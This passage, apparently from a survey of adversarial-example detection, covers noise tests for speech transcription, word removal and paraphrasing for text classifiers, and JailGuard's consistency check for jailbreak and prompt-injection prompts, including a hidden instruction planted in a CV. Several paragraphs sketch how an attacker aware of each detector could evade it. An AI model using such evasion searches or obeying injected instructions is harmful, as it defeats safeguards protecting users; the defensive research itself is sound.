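The attacks came from a genetic algorithm that uses neither gradients nor information about the detector. Rajaratnam and Kalita acknowledge that their results do not show that the detector would withstand an attack designed against it.

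### Comparing transcripts

Systems that transcribe whole sentences do not produce a single label. They cut the audio into short frames, compute a logit for each character in each frame, and pass all the logits to a decoder, which searches for the most likely text. Park, Ji and Kim (2021), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, leave the audio alone and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the logits. The decoder then produces a second transcript, which they compare with the first using the character error rate:

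CER = (insertions + substitutions + deletions) / number of characters in the first transcript

In one example, noise changed the transcript of a clean recording from "fresh nell" to "fresh gnell", one insertion in ten characters, for an edit rate of 10%. For an attacked recording, noise changed "is advers" to "iesi hiayof vverse", which takes ten edits to nine characters, a rate of 111%. The detector averages the rate over four noise draws and flags recordings whose average is above 60%.

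The method works because the attacked recordings had smaller gaps between the two highest logits in a frame. The gap was mostly around 4 to 6 for attacks and often larger for clean recordings. The difference between two independent noise draws has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2. Noise therefore reverses a gap of 5 about 12% of the time and a gap of 10 about 1% of the time.

The test is very different from one that adds noise to the input, because the noise never passes through the network and the test therefore cannot measure how the network behaves near the recording. The noise changes the log-odds by the same random amounts for clean and attacked recordings, as pixel noise does on a linear classifier. All the information comes from the original logits, and a defender might do as well by computing the margins directly. But the decoder turns many small margins into a single number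 that is easy to interpret.

Park and colleagues tested the DeepSpeech system with attacks fed in as files and with attacks played through a loudspeaker and recorded on a phone:

| Attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, audio version (file) | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Attack without gradients (file) | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Attack built to survive playback (loudspeaker) | 493 of 500 | 3 of 500 |
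| Metamorph (loudspeaker) | 15 of 16 | 0 of 4 |

A detector that applies random audio filters caught only 7 of the 500 attacks in the third row. Those attacks were optimised to work despite echoes and background noise, so they also survive a defender's filters. Adding noise to the logits avoids this problem and takes little compute, because only the decoder has to run again. However, playback makes clean recordings less stable. At the chosen noise level, noise had an estimated 2% chance of changing the top character for clean files, compared with 24% for clean recordings played through the loudspeaker.

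Park and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the detector. They predict that such an attack would be difficult because it would have to produce both the target sentence and large margins. But the Carlini-Wagner attack on images already has a setting for producing larger margins, the confidence parameter κ. The attacker would probably have to make larger changes to the audio, and the experiments do not show whether people would hear them.

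### Removing or replacing words

Nobody can add 0.05 to a word. An attacker who wants to fool a text classifier replaces characters or words, or rewrites whole sentences, and a defender has to disturb the text in similar ways. The simplest way is to remove one word at a time and compare the class scores. If w is the text and w₋ᵢ is the text without its i-th word, the change in log-odds is

g_{y,z}(w, i) = f_{y,z}(w₋ᵢ) − f_{y,z}(w)

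Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "The plot is dull and the acting is awful" as negative. An attacker replaces "awful" with "atrocious", and the classifier now labels the review positive, with log-odds of −1.5 for "negative" against "positive". If removing "atrocious" raises the log-odds to 1.0 and removing any other word barely changes them, the error depends on one word, which suggests an attack.

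Clean text can react in the same way. Removing "not" from "The film is not good" reverses its meaning, so the classifier should change its answer. Such false alarms are a particular problem for text, because weak pixel noise almost never changes what a photograph shows. The defender can reduce false alarms by replacing words with synonyms instead of removing words. Morimoto and colleagues list several detectors for text, including one that uses word frequencies to guide the substitutions.

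Testing every word of a long text takes many runs, so a defender might instead make copies of the text and remove words from each at random. If the attacker has changed two words out of 20 and each word has a 20% chance of being removed from a given copy, only 36% of the copies lose at least one of the two. Averaging over the copies would hide much of the effect. Using the largest change, or the quantiles that Huang and colleagues use for images, would preserve it.

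A language model can also rewrite the whole text. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write several versions with the same meaning, run a harmful-content classifier on the original and the rewrites, and average the probabilities. If the classifier gives an altered threat a probability of 0.1 but gives each of four rewrites 0.8, the average is 0.66, and the system treats the text as harmful. This corrects the label without deciding whether an attack took place. A detector could use the same five probabilities to flag an attack, because the softmax change Δ between the altered threat and each rewrite is 1.4.

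Rewriting covers attacks at every level. Chai and colleagues describe one attack that swaps letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, which people do not notice. Attacks with lookalike and invisible characters cut one hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. Removing single words would do little against a text with many altered letters, but a language model can rewrite the text in ordinary spelling.

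Chai and colleagues prove that the probability of a correct answer has a lower bound that rises with the number of rewrites. They assume that the rewrites keep the meaning and that the classifier is usually right about ordinary text. An attacker who knows the method could look for a wording of the message that the classifier still gets wrong after most rewrites. Each rewrite also requires a call to a language model, which can take far more computation than running the classifier.

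### Comparing a language model's responses

An attacker who targets a chatbot usually wants a particular kind of response rather than a wrong label. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce content it is supposed to refuse. In a hijacking attack, also called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in their CV so that a screening system recommends them.

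In *JailGuard*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) apply a noise test to both text and image-text prompts. They observe that many attack prompts depend on exact wording, because the attacker found them through a long search or built them from a template. Their detector creates up to eight altered copies of a prompt, sends each to the model and flags the prompt if the responses differ by more than a threshold. If the prompt contains an image, the detector can alter the image instead of the text.

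A simplified version shows how the comparison works. Suppose the detector only records whether the model complies or refuses. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and if the model complies k times, the share of pairs that disagree is

k(8 − k) / 28

This is 57% if the model complies with four copies and refuses four, 25% if it refuses one, and zero if it gives the same answer to all eight. Harmless questions should get similar answers every time. Openly harmful requests that the model always refuses should too, and the detector can safely let them pass.

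Zhang and colleagues tried 18 ways of altering prompts, of which 16 make random changes and two target the parts that seem most important. Different alterations worked best against different attacks, so the default version of their detector combines three. They tested it on 11,000 prompts with 15 types of attack, and it classified 86.1% of text prompts and 82.9% of image prompts correctly. The best competing detectors were about 12 percentage points less accurate. These results come from GPT-3.5 and MiniGPT-4, which are far behind current models. The settings also have to be tuned for each model.

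The accuracy on harmless prompts was only somewhat above 80%. Some false alarms may be hard to avoid, because a language model can give quite different answers to the same prompt, such as two poems that have little in common.

The detector also needs much more computation than a noise test on images, because the model must generate eight extra responses for every prompt. Using four copies halves the number of extra responses, and Zhang and colleagues found that this did not greatly reduce accuracy.

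The formula also shows how an attacker could evade the simplified detector. A prompt is easiest to catch when half of its altered copies still work, but if all of them work, it gets the same score as a harmless question. An attacker who knows how the detector alters prompts can alter candidate prompts in similar ways and keep the candidates that still work. This gradient-free search is the text version of optimising an image over many noise draws.
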